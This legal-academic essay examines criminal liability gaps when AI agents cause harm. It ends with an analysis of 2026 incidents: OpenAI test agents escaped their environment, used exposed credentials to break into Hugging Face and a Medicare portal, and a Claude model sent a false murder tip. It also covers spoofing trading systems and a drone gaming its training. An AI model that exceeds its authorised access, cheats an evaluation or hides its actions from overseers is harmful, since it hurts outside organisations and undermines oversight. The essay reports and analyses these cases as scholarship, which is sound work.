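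- The system's goal-directedness stands in for intent. Evidence could include the reward function, which is the formula that determines what the system learns to pursue, or the examples used to train it.
- Its predictive processing stands in for foresight. Evidence could include risk scores or warnings in its logs.
- Its safety architecture stands in for care. Evidence could include filters, testing and requirements for human approval.

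For the last of these, Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from negligence law. Failing to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost $50,000 a year to make users approve every new agent the system creates, and without approval there is a 2 percent annual chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so leaving out the approval step is careless, assuming the step would prevent the loss.

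The Operational Agency Graph is a diagram of these relationships, with people, organisations and AI systems as its nodes. Arrows show who influenced whom, with a label for the kind of influence and a weight for its legal importance. Mukherjee and Chang use heavy, moderate and light weights, but a court could choose another scale.

In their example, a system called CreatorBot receives a request for a market report and creates ScraperBots that copy protected material. The table shows the links in two versions of the case.

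| Link | Assumed evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to CreatorBot | The reward function put speed above legal compliance; tests had shown that the system favoured infringing sources; a weak blocklist was its main safeguard | Heavy |
| User to CreatorBot, ordinary request | The user asked for a report on renewable energy and did not know about the other agents | Light |
| User to CreatorBot, unlawful request | The user told it to bypass restrictions on a competitor's research site | Heavy |
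| CreatorBot to ScraperBots | CreatorBot launched the copying agents without asking the user | Carries fault from the earlier links |

The last link matters because the developer might argue that CreatorBot broke the causal chain by making its own decision. Mukherjee and Chang answer that launching the ScraperBots was a predictable result of the developer's design. The graph therefore points mainly to the developer when the request is ordinary, and to both the developer and the user when it is unlawful, though the user's instruction may then limit the developer's liability.

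The graph can include companies that have never shared information. It assesses each company's own contribution without combining their knowledge. This is useful in a civil case, where a court can divide damages between defendants, but less useful in a criminal case, where guilt cannot be divided. A prosecutor must still prove every element of the offence against each defendant, or find a rule that attributes the missing element to that defendant.

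### Whether software's behaviour can prove a person's fault

Mukherjee and Chang defend their proxies by noting that courts already infer mental states from indirect evidence. A company's policies and internal reports can show what it wanted and what risks it understood. They argue that an AI system's goals, logs and safeguards can be used the same way because people chose how to build it.

The CreatorBot example makes this look easier than it is, because most of the evidence against the developer is about people. Engineers wrote a reward function that put speed first, testers reported the infringement, and someone chose the weak blocklist. A court could infer recklessness from that evidence without using the software's behaviour as a substitute for anyone's state of mind.

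Suppose the engineers prioritised legal compliance and the tests found no problem, but CreatorBot still learned to copy protected material. Its behaviour would show that the system used an unlawful method, but not that anyone wanted it to. Training can produce behaviour that the designers did not choose, so a system's apparent purpose is weaker evidence of human intent than a policy written by a company's managers.

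The proxy for foresight has a similar weakness. A warning that nobody read gives the developer only constructive knowledge, and many crimes require actual knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang would also consider what the system learned from its training data. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every common fraud, so if all of that counted, its developer could hardly call any fraud unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that courts would have to decide how far this principle goes.

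Mukherjee and Chang also accept that some new behaviour may be impossible to trace to a particular design choice, especially when agents from many developers influence one another on a shared platform. They suggest adding the platform operator to the graph and asking whether it should have restricted or monitored the agents. That might show that the operator was careless, but not that it intended to commit the crime.

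Mukherjee and Chang deliberately avoid strict liability in Operational Agency because they want to protect developers who act in good faith. They would find no fault if neither a reasonable developer nor the system's own warnings could have identified the danger. If that were true of Krook's pyramid scheme, its graph would have light links from the developer and the user, and then a link from the agent to honest taskers. The graph would show how the fraud happened, but nobody would be guilty of it.

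## Those who would close the gap by other rules

If the user, the developer and all the taskers in Krook's pyramid scheme acted honestly, neither the collective knowledge doctrine nor innocent agency can make anyone guilty. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with that, because they think such a harm is either an accident or the result of someone's earlier carelessness, for which the law already has rules. Other writers would change the law to judge companies by how they organise their work, make it a crime to create the danger, restrict what defendants may argue, or allow the AI system itself to be convicted.

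These proposals differ in how they affect the three gaps (divided knowledge, a guilty person who acts through software or an unwitting helper, and harm that nobody intended) and in what a conviction means. A company convicted of poor supervision rather than fraud is condemned only as a bad supervisor, not as a cheat, even if its victims lost the same amount.

### Blaming whoever released the system

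In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, the philosophers Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann reject Matthias's view that people are responsible only for what they can control. They give the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk and drove anyway. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can't predict which civilians it will kill, but he knows, or ought to know, that it may kill some.

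Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so the two halves of the definition contradict each other.

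An apparent gap may be a blameless accident, as when the sun dazzles a sober and careful driver. Otherwise somebody is to blame for an earlier choice, just as a drunk driver who can no longer steer properly is to blame for choosing to drive. With an autonomous machine, that person may be an engineer, manufacturer or regulator who was nowhere near the accident. The same reasoning applies to anyone who sets up an AI agent to do wrong in the hope of escaping blame.

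Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people often believe in gaps because they imagine a human doing what the machine did. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, for example, observed that a human who did what an autonomous weapon had done would be charged with a war crime. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that a young child may be a better comparison. If a six-year-old burns down a house, few people think the law is defective because it cannot convict him of arson.

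The difficulty remains for criminal lawyers, who can describe the gap without assuming that anyone deserves blame. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, discuss cases in which an AI system chooses, as a means to its goal, conduct that would be a crime if a person had intended it, and no human has the required fault. In their example, a firm tells a trading system to maximise profit, and the system learns to "spoof" the market by placing large orders that it plans to cancel.

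They contrast this with Navinder Sarao, whose spoofing they blame for setting off the 2010 "flash crash" in American share prices. Investigators could trace his program's behaviour to a strategy he had chosen, whereas nobody chose the strategy of the system that taught itself to spoof. The firm may have been careless in releasing that system, but market manipulation is a crime of intent, so carelessness is not enough for a conviction.

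The philosopher Christian List, whom Veluwenkamp and Hindriks quote, makes the related point that humans may bear less responsibility than a person would have borne for doing the same thing. A lesser charge can make up part of the difference for a homicide, but not for the false certificate.

Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, thinks it better to accept such a gap than to convict people who were not at fault. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that gaps can even be valuable in decisions where every option sacrifices something morally important. By contrast, *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes that people voluntarily take responsibility for harms that fall into a gap. That might suit a hospital that offers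 its patients an explanation and compensation, but accepting responsibility for a harm does not mean that a person had criminal intent.

Existing offences of recklessness and negligence close only part of the gap left by unintended harm and do not address divided knowledge. They also condemn the defendant only for taking a risk, which is accurate but less severe than a conviction for intent.

### Judging the organisation

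A dozen engineers and managers may each be slightly careless without any of them committing an offence, but the Australian Criminal Code lets a court consider whether the company itself is at fault. Under section 12.3, a company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove authorisation or permission by showing that the company's corporate culture encouraged or tolerated breaches of the law, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. For offences of negligence, section 12.4 lets the court add up the conduct of any number of employees.

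Suppose the company in the certificate example had spent years rewarding staff for sending certificates quickly, and had ignored warnings that many were false. An Australian court applying section 12.3 could hold that the company permitted false statements, even if nobody knew that this certificate was false. The company had no such culture in the original example, so it would probably escape conviction.

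Section 12.3 therefore allows a company to be convicted of an offence of intent or knowledge in some cases of divided knowledge. Critics of the collective knowledge doctrine would object that failing to maintain a good culture sounds like negligence. A defender of the section could reply that a company that profits from breaches it chose to tolerate is much closer to a deliberate offender than to a careless one. That reply is persuasive when managers tolerated breaches, but less so when they only neglected training.

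Systems intentionality, a related idea developed by the Australian scholar Elise Bant, holds that a company's intentions lie in its systems, policies and practices. Krook would apply it to AI developers, relying on *Productivity Partners* (2024), a civil case in which Australia's highest court considered a college that had dropped safeguards from its enrolment process. Under the approach he quotes, a court can attribute the actions of automated processes to a company if those actions arise from a system that senior people authorised. Krook would infer recklessness from a poor safety culture and a lack of testing.

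This approach works better for some developers than for others. A developer that saw its agent commit fraud in testing and then cancelled further tests has shown what it was willing to risk, but one that never tested may not have been aware of a risk, and so may not have been reckless. Systems intentionality is also of little use when an agent learned an unlawful method despite careful design, because the method does not reflect any policy of the company.

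In *Forms of Robot Liability*, the German scholar Weigend also starts from defective organisation but asks for less condemnation. He rejects transferring a robot's fault to its company as if the robot were an employee, because a robot does not make blameworthy decisions. He would punish a company that controls and benefits from a robot if it trained or supervised the robot badly and could have avoided the harm with proper diligence. He would require at least negligence, because he fears stricter liability would discourage useful technology.

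Weigend's rule could apply even if nobody could explain the malfunction or trace it to a particular person. It would cover much of the unintended harm, but would treat it only as negligence. Legislatures would still have to choose among the possible defendants. For a self-driving car, these include the designer, the manufacturer, the programmer, the seller and any company that owns it.

### Failing to prevent an offence

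Another approach is to punish a company for failing to stop someone else's crime. Under Austrian law, as Weigend describes it, a company can be liable for an employee's offence if management could have prevented it, or made it much harder to commit, by taking proper care. Krook notes that the UK has imposed duties to prevent bribery, tax evasion and fraud.

The British fraud offence came into force in September 2025 and applies to large organisations. An organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other person providing services for it commits fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients, but it has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any senior manager knew about the fraud. The offence therefore gives companies a reason to supervise their staff.

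The offence is useful when one employee has the whole guilty mind. If B hides the contractor's file so that A will sign a false certificate and the company will keep its government work, the company may be guilty of failing to prevent B's fraud, even if B is junior. But if A and B were both honest, nobody committed a fraud for the company to prevent. The same is true if an AI agent sent the certificate on its own.

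Parliament could extend the offence to acts by software that would be fraud if an employee had done them. Courts would then have to decide when software's behaviour is equivalent to dishonesty. A simpler version would not require dishonesty. The company would be guilty if it made a false statement and lacked reasonable procedures for checking it. This would cover cases where knowledge was divided and cases where nobody intended to make a false statement. The company would be guilty of inadequate checking rather than lying, which seems right if all its staff were honest.

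### Strict liability and endangerment offences

Krook proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of a guilty mind, for users and taskers when the danger is common knowledge. One of his models is the British Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable for harm without being at fault. He would treat the user as the "keeper" of the AI agent. He would also create strict liability offences for developers where AI agents cause systemic harm, and he compares these developers to chemical manufacturers whose products get into the water supply.

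The case for this is mainly practical. Prosecutors would not have to reconstruct what anyone knew, and developers would have a strong reason to take precautions. But the Animals Act deals with compensation, and convicting someone without fault is a much larger step than making him pay for damage. Krook himself notes that people still find ways to bypass AI safeguards after more than twenty years of research on such attacks. A developer could therefore be convicted for failing to stop attacks that nobody knows how to prevent.

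Strict liability would be harshest on taskers, who often know only their own part of the plan. Krook's alternative, a duty of care, is easier to defend. Under it, a tasker who accepted a huge money transfer without asking questions might be negligent, while one who booked a hall for an ordinary meeting would not be.

Strict liability would be less unfair if it applied only to companies, was punished only with fines, and allowed a defence for those that took every reasonable precaution. The offence would then resemble negligence, except that the company would have to prove it had been careful. It would cover much unintended harm and make divided knowledge irrelevant, but only because a conviction would no longer imply that the defendant knew anything.

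Krook also considers making it a crime to bypass an AI system's safeguards, and in his conclusion he would require intent. The offence would make it easier to prosecute a user who plainly wanted to misuse an agent but whose exact plan is unclear. It would need an exception for researchers who bypass safeguards to find weaknesses. It would not help with the pyramid scheme, because the user did not bypass any safeguards.

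Sachoulidou discusses endangerment offences, which punish someone for creating a danger whether or not harm follows. A legislature might prohibit releasing an AI system that has unlimited capacity to learn and lacks sufficient safeguards. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a particular engineer's decision caused a particular death, which can be very difficult when hundreds of people worked on the system.

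She worries most that such offences might hold back useful learning and make criminal law too broad. She also doubts that most EU countries have the expertise to draft them, because they develop few AI systems. The EU as a whole has limited powers over criminal law.

A more precise offence would answer part of this objection. It could punish a developer for releasing a system without running specified tests, or for ignoring a duty to monitor it after sale. Everything else could fall under the doctrine of permissible risk, by which the law accepts the danger that remains after people have taken proper care. Societies already accept deaths from cars on this basis. Sachoulidou favours regulation, but warns that nobody yet knows where to set the limit for AI, and that companies that help write the standards may prefer cheap precautions to safe ones.

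Endangerment offences deal only with unintended harm, and they condemn the defendant for the reckless or careless release itself. Canato (2025), in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep criminal law out of such cases. She prefers non-criminal strict liability for breaches of technical and safety standards, together with restorative justice, which brings those affected together to repair the harm. This avoids convicting people without fault, but it also removes criminal condemnation.

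### Deterring the machine

Nerantzi and Sartor argue that lawyers have spent too long asking whom to blame. They propose a separate system to deter AI agents, based on the economic theory of crime, which assumes that offenders weigh the expected gains of an offence against the expected losses. The theory describes real criminals badly, but Nerantzi and Sartor think it suits an AI system built to maximise a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome.

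In their example, a trading system gains 10 units from manipulating the market if nobody detects it, but only 8 if someone does, because its owner's reputation suffers. Honest trading brings 2 units. The law then adds a sanction for detected manipulation. The first two rows of the table use their figures, and the last row changes only the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Sanction | Expected value of manipulation | Expected value of honest trading |
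|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | None | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6 | 2 |
| 20 percent | 100 | 0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4 | 2 |
| 5 percent | 100 | 0.05 × (8 − 100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.9 | 2 |

With a 20 percent chance of detection, a sanction of 100 makes honest trading the better choice. At 5 percent, manipulation is the better choice again, and the sanction would have to exceed 158 to deter it. Nerantzi and Sartor assume that the system can predict the chance of detection but not influence it. This assumption fails if an agent can delete its logs or disguise its orders, and the sanction gives the agent a reason to do so.

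The proposal also depends on the system weighing sanctions against expected gains. A trading program with an explicit financial goal may do this, but an AI agent built on a language model may not calculate expected value. Nerantzi and Sartor recognise that developers could instead build systems that treat legal rules as commands. They prefer sanctions partly because one mechanism could handle both crimes and civil wrongs such as breach of contract, where paying compensation is sometimes better for everyone than complying.

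A research project at the Max Planck Institute connects this idea to human fault by proposing to punish only people who fail to build a compliance mechanism into their AI agents or who delegate to them carelessly. This would be close to an endangerment offence and would cover some of the people behind unintended crimes. Nerantzi and Sartor's own system would not condemn anyone, which they consider a strength. It leaves the criminal law for humans unchanged, so courts need not stretch "intent" to include people who had none.

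### Forbidding the defence that the AI acted on its own

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as Assembly Bill 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts reports that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and that some AI developers had already tried the argument.

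The section applies to civil claims. It refers to an action involving a plaintiff, and Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office says it binds "civil defendants" (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) supports treating AI agents like employees in this respect because companies would otherwise have another incentive to replace staff with software, which is much the same reason Diamantis gives. The paper contrasts this with treating AI as a product, and notes that the EU applies strict product liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

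California did not go that far. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a collection of AI laws, the defendant can also point to the fault of other people or companies. A plaintiff suing for negligence must still show a lack of ordinary care, a requirement the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists as part of existing law.

A developer could therefore rephrase the forbidden argument that the agent acted on its own, and say instead that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The ban still has some effect, because the developer cannot treat the agent's independence as a complete answer and has to discuss its own tests, warnings and precautions.

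A similar rule in criminal law would help most against a user who ordered a crime and then claimed that the agent's choice broke the causal chain. It would not combine divided knowledge or supply a missing intent. If the user in the pyramid scheme says he wanted only lawful profit, he is denying an element that the prosecution must prove, whatever he says about the agent. A legislature could prevent this denial only by making him prove his innocence or by removing the mental element, which would make the offence one of strict liability.

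### Convicting the AI system

Under Hallevy's direct liability model, the AI system would be the offender. According to Canato, Hallevy thinks advanced systems may meet both the physical and mental requirements of an offence, and sees no valid reason to exempt them. Weigend finds an argument by Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder more sophisticated. On their account, criminal law responds when someone breaks rules that society expects them to follow, and free will is something people attribute to one another. If people came to expect the same of robots, a robot's crime could weaken the rules as a human's does, and a conviction could reaffirm them.

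Supporters of convicting AI systems often compare them with companies, which the law convicts although they have no conscience. Weigend replies that companies make decisions through people who can understand a conviction, compensate victims and change how the business works. A robot can do none of this, although engineers can retrain it. He also doubts that retribution makes sense for something that cannot feel punished or connect the punishment with what it did.

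A system may also learn the wrong lesson from a penalty. Weigend describes a drone in training that had to stay inside a circle. When it left, someone switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone learned to leave the circle whenever it came near the edge, because someone would then carry it back.

Krook asks what a court would punish. If it banned one running copy of an agent, the user could open a new chat and start again. If it punished the whole model, the punishment would also affect millions of copies that had done nothing wrong. He adds that a system can express remorse without feeling any, which might lead people to think it had reformed.

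The practical case for direct liability is strongest for agents with no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) imagines an AI system that trades shares through bank accounts it controls and could continue for a long time without human oversight. Krook discusses a proposal to group each user's agents into an "Algorithmic Corporation" that can hold money, so that a court could fine or even bankrupt it. Its money could pay for compensation, but the proposal depends on linking the agents to a user.

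Convicting the AI agent would fill the gap left by unintended crimes, at least formally. If courts attributed the agent's guilt to the company as they attribute an employee's, the company might also be guilty of knowingly making a false statement. It would then be fully condemned even though all its staff had been honest. If a user had ordered the crime, the agent would no longer be an innocent go-between, and prosecutors would have to treat the user as its accomplice.

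*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that philosophers mean different things by responsibility in this debate. Some ask whether an AI system could deserve punishment, others whether it could owe an explanation for what it did. A system might be able to give an explanation without deserving punishment. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, and that doing so might deter crime and express society's disapproval. But they reject the idea because of its drawbacks and the radical legal changes it would require. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

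## What the incidents of 2026 show when the doctrines are applied to them

In 2026, AI agents under test at two leading developers broke into other organisations' computers and sent a police website a false tip about a murder. A person who did these things deliberately would probably have committed a crime. No court has ruled on whether anyone is criminally liable for the three incidents discussed here, so the analysis below only applies the general rules to the published facts.

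### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents got onto the internet and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Using login credentials they found exposed online, they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

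OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs, but different people had seen different ones.

| Date | Who | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | An agent had used an improvised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Incident responders | Agents in a hacking test were using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
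| 5 July | Incident responders | There had been an administrator-level break-in on that server, which they took offline |
| 5–6 July | Leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents | They did not realise that the message board existed or how significant the agents' messages were |
| 20 July | Incident responders | OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the attack that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July |

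The most likely American charge is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, so carelessly deploying an agent is not enough.

The doctrine of innocent agency fails here because nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the intrusion into Hugging Face. The testers wanted the agents to hack only targets set up for the purpose. In the Law Commission's example, a man who sends a boy to steal a video recorder is still guilty when the boy takes a radio instead, because the man wanted a theft. The testers wanted an authorised exercise, so they had no criminal purpose that could extend to the intrusion.

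A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the court combined what different employees knew. The court could then find that when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the company knew that its agents had reached the internet against its rules, had probably taken over an internal server and were sharing information. That is good evidence that it knew of a risk. But in the trucking and bank cases, the facts that employees knew made up the violation itself. The intrusion had not yet happened when OpenAI restarted the tests, so no employee could have known any part of it. The company had also blocked the routes it had found, and the agents got out through a different flaw that was unknown at the time.

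Awareness of a risk would support a charge of recklessness, but the Act does not punish reckless access. One of its offences covers recklessly causing damage, but only when the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

The narrower rules don't help the prosecution much either. Sarch's rule requires a senior manager who obstructed the flow of information, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone kept these teams apart to avoid liability. Diamantis would ask whether most similar companies could easily have connected the warnings, but the industry is too small and new to be a good standard of comparison. Very few companies run tests like these, and one of them, Anthropic, has reported that its own models took offensive action against real targets during hacking exercises.

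The answer could change if the agents' own records counted as the company's knowledge. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and posted them where other agents could use them. By the next day, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's system. On this view, OpenAI knew about the intrusion while it was happening. Diamantis's comparison with human staff might also establish intent, since a jury would readily convict a human tester who used strangers' passwords to get into another company's servers and look for the answers.

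Fortune (2026) reported the incident under a heading saying that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted OpenAI's explanation that the models were only trying to solve the evaluation. That explanation gives a motive but doesn't show that the models lacked knowledge. A student who breaks into a school office to copy an exam paper may only want to pass, but he still knows he is breaking in. OpenAI would have a better defence under the rule that an employer is liable only for offences committed at least partly for its benefit, because a test is of little use to the company if the agents cheat.

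### The Medicare portal

An earlier intrusion took longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was working on a request to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

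Nothing in the documents suggests that anyone at OpenAI noticed the incident at the time. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed an address Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff found the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

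Section 478.1 of the Australian Criminal Code makes it an offence to intentionally cause unauthorised access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Data is restricted only if it is behind some form of access control. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this data was not, because the agent needed no account or password.

Under the Code, a person causes unauthorised access if his conduct "substantially contributes" to it, which could describe the employee who started the agent. The physical part of this offence therefore does not require innocent agency, and the Code's rule on innocent agents covers only the conduct of another person and probably does not extend to software. But whoever asked for research on medical spending did not intend a break-in, and neither doctrine supplies that intent.

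A court would also have little knowledge to combine. By 19 June, one OpenAI team had seen an agent in a different project reach the internet when it was not supposed to. Together with the request for research, that gave the company a reason to watch its agents, but not knowledge that one of them was entering a government computer.

The log of the run must have contained something closer to the truth, since the security team later found the incident by reviewing such records. Perrier's formula would give that log a low score in June if finding one bad run meant searching billions. The score would rise once OpenAI had built a good way to search the logs, even though the log had not changed. A company that delayed doing so would therefore count as knowing less.

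An Australian prosecutor could instead argue that OpenAI's corporate culture tolerated this kind of behaviour. The decision not to stop the hacking test after the alert of 27 June could support this argument, but it came eight days after the Medicare breach. It would be more relevant to the intrusion into Hugging Face, though a single decision by on-call staff is weak evidence of a culture.

### The false murder tip

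The third incident involved a false tip rather than a break-in. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, on the Philadelphia police site PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about one of the killings. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October.

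Pennsylvania law makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. A person who filled in that form as an exercise would know they had nothing to report. No one at Anthropic seems to have known that the model would visit this site, let alone what it would write there, so there is no guilty person who could have acted through it.

Of the three incidents, this one is most like the false certificate. Suppose one engineer knew that the system would submit forms on live websites, and another knew that it would fill them with invented information. It is easy to conclude from these two facts that real organisations would receive false information, and with enough pages this was almost certain to happen. A court using the permissive version of the collective knowledge doctrine might attribute that combined knowledge to Anthropic.

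But the offence is about the police, and the conclusion is only that somebody will receive invented text. Most of those submissions would be a nuisance to a shop or a newsletter. To convict, a court would have to infer knowledge about this form from near certainty about forms in general, the same problem as with the company whose agent breaks the law once in every thousand tasks. The prosecution's case would be stronger if the engineers had seen police sites on the list of pages, because a single engineer might then have known enough, and the court would not need to combine what different engineers knew.

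Anthropic disclosed a related case in which its model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. If the engineers had told it to stop there, the instruction would help a prosecutor who has to prove that they were aware of the risk. It would also be good evidence that they did not want the forms sent.

### Knowledge that came later

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it emailed Services Australia. The delay may deserve criticism, and OpenAI has apologised for it, but it does not make anyone guilty of the breach, because the act and the guilty mind must exist at the same time. The agent's access had ended long before anyone at OpenAI found out.

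Later knowledge does matter if the act is still going on. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), an English driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. The court convicted him of assault because he was still applying force when he formed the guilty mind. By that reasoning, an OpenAI employee who realised on 12 July that agents were inside Hugging Face and let them carry on could have been guilty from that point. OpenAI says it made the connection on 20 July, a week after the intrusion, and told Hugging Face the same day.

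Whether the harm is still developing can also matter. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire and then did nothing about it. Claude's tip led to nothing, but if detectives had been pursuing an innocent man because of it, and someone at Anthropic had discovered the mistake and kept quiet, a court might have reasoned the same way.

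The comparison is less clear for Medicare. The portal's weakness remained open while OpenAI knew about it and Services Australia did not, so another intruder could have used it. But the weakness existed before OpenAI's agent found it. Some of the delay was also on the Australian side. Information Age reports that the news took nine days from OpenAI's email to reach the Prime Minister's office.

Silence is not usually a crime either. American law punishes people who conceal a felony they know about, but there must be a felony to conceal, and courts require some active step to hide it. If nobody had the guilty mind for the intrusion, there was legally no felony. The responsibility gap can therefore leave a cover-up unpunished as well as the original act, unless the legislature creates a separate duty to report.

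What a company learns from one incident counts when it runs the next test. A developer that started an agent without safeguards on the open internet in October 2026 would do so knowing about the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. Recklessness would be much easier to prove against that developer, although the unauthorised access offences discussed here would still require more than recklessness.

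### What the models can be said to have known

An experiment Anthropic ran on its own incidents bears on whether a model knows what it is doing. The company edited the record of a run to make the situation look less like a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 gave more weight to the chance of real harm but kept attacking.

This result is mixed under the behavioural test that Abbott and Sarch suggested, because what the model wrote changed with the evidence but its plan did not.

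One explanation is that the model took the danger to be real and attacked anyway. That would count against a human defendant, since knowledge doesn't have to affect his conduct to meet the legal standard. A burglar who knows that a house is occupied and still goes in has the same knowledge as one who turns back. The model's continued attack therefore does not show that it lacked knowledge.

Alternatively, the model may still have thought it was probably in a simulation. The edits made it more likely that the target was real but did not prove it. A person who carries on while believing that harm is possible but unlikely is closer to recklessness than to knowledge.

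Even that reading is generous if the model's written reasoning does not reliably reflect how it reaches decisions. Anthropic's testers had also told the model to carry out a cyberattack as an exercise, which complicates the matter further. A human tester whose employer has assured him that a target is authorised may keep believing it despite some odd signs, and a jury might accept that his belief was honest.

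Prosecutors often use concealment to prove a guilty mind. Anthropic says that in the incidents it reviewed, Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions and in some cases tried to stop the task. A jury would probably count both in a human defendant's favour. The evidence is less clear in the intrusion into Hugging Face, where OpenAI reports that one agent encrypted a private archive and split it into parts before uploading it to a public page. If a human did this, it might look like an attempt to hide the theft, but it could also be a way of keeping private data from strangers.

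The main use of this evidence in a trial would be against people, since it cannot make the model guilty under current law. A developer or deployer who had read Anthropic's results could not easily claim to have believed that an agent would hold back once it saw signs that its target was real.

### When the agent acts for a customer

In these incidents, agents acted for developers or testers who had no dealings with the people affected. A customer's agent raises a different question, because the customer usually has permission to use the website. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also taken another customer off a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could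 not undo it.

If the agent is the user's tool, the user changed the waiting list, but without the intent or knowledge that the Australian offence requires. He is like the father whose son brings home milk without paying for it. If he discovers what happened and gives the agent the same instructions the next week, he can no longer claim ignorance.

The company that supplies the agent is in a different position, which depends on who is accessing the website. Amazon's civil case against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its users, raised this question. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer has the customer's permission and needs no other. Amazon argued that Perplexity was entering Amazon's computers and needed Amazon's permission.

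If the customer alone is accessing the site, Perplexity is no more an intruder than the maker of an ordinary browser, and it could be criminally liable only for helping a customer commit an offence. If Perplexity is accessing the site, the customer's consent may not be enough to authorise it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation when it kept entering users' accounts, with their consent, after Facebook had told it in writing to stop.

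A written demand of that kind also affects the mental element. In the Hugging Face and Services Australia incidents, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone at OpenAI who knew about the access when it took place. But if a company receives a letter objecting to its agent and then sends the agent back, people there know what the company is doing and who objects. Prosecutors then do not need to combine what different employees knew, and the only dispute left is whether the law required the website's permission.

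### The official responses

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. At that point, no one had connected the attack with OpenAI. On 23 July, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Developers would have to report only a short list of serious events, and only if they occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The intrusion into Hugging Face began in structured testing, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

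Australia has gone further towards changing its criminal law. In late September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that a law enforcement response to the Medicare breach was possible. By 10 November, Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) was citing a Guardian report that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. That day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it would create an AI safety regulator. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

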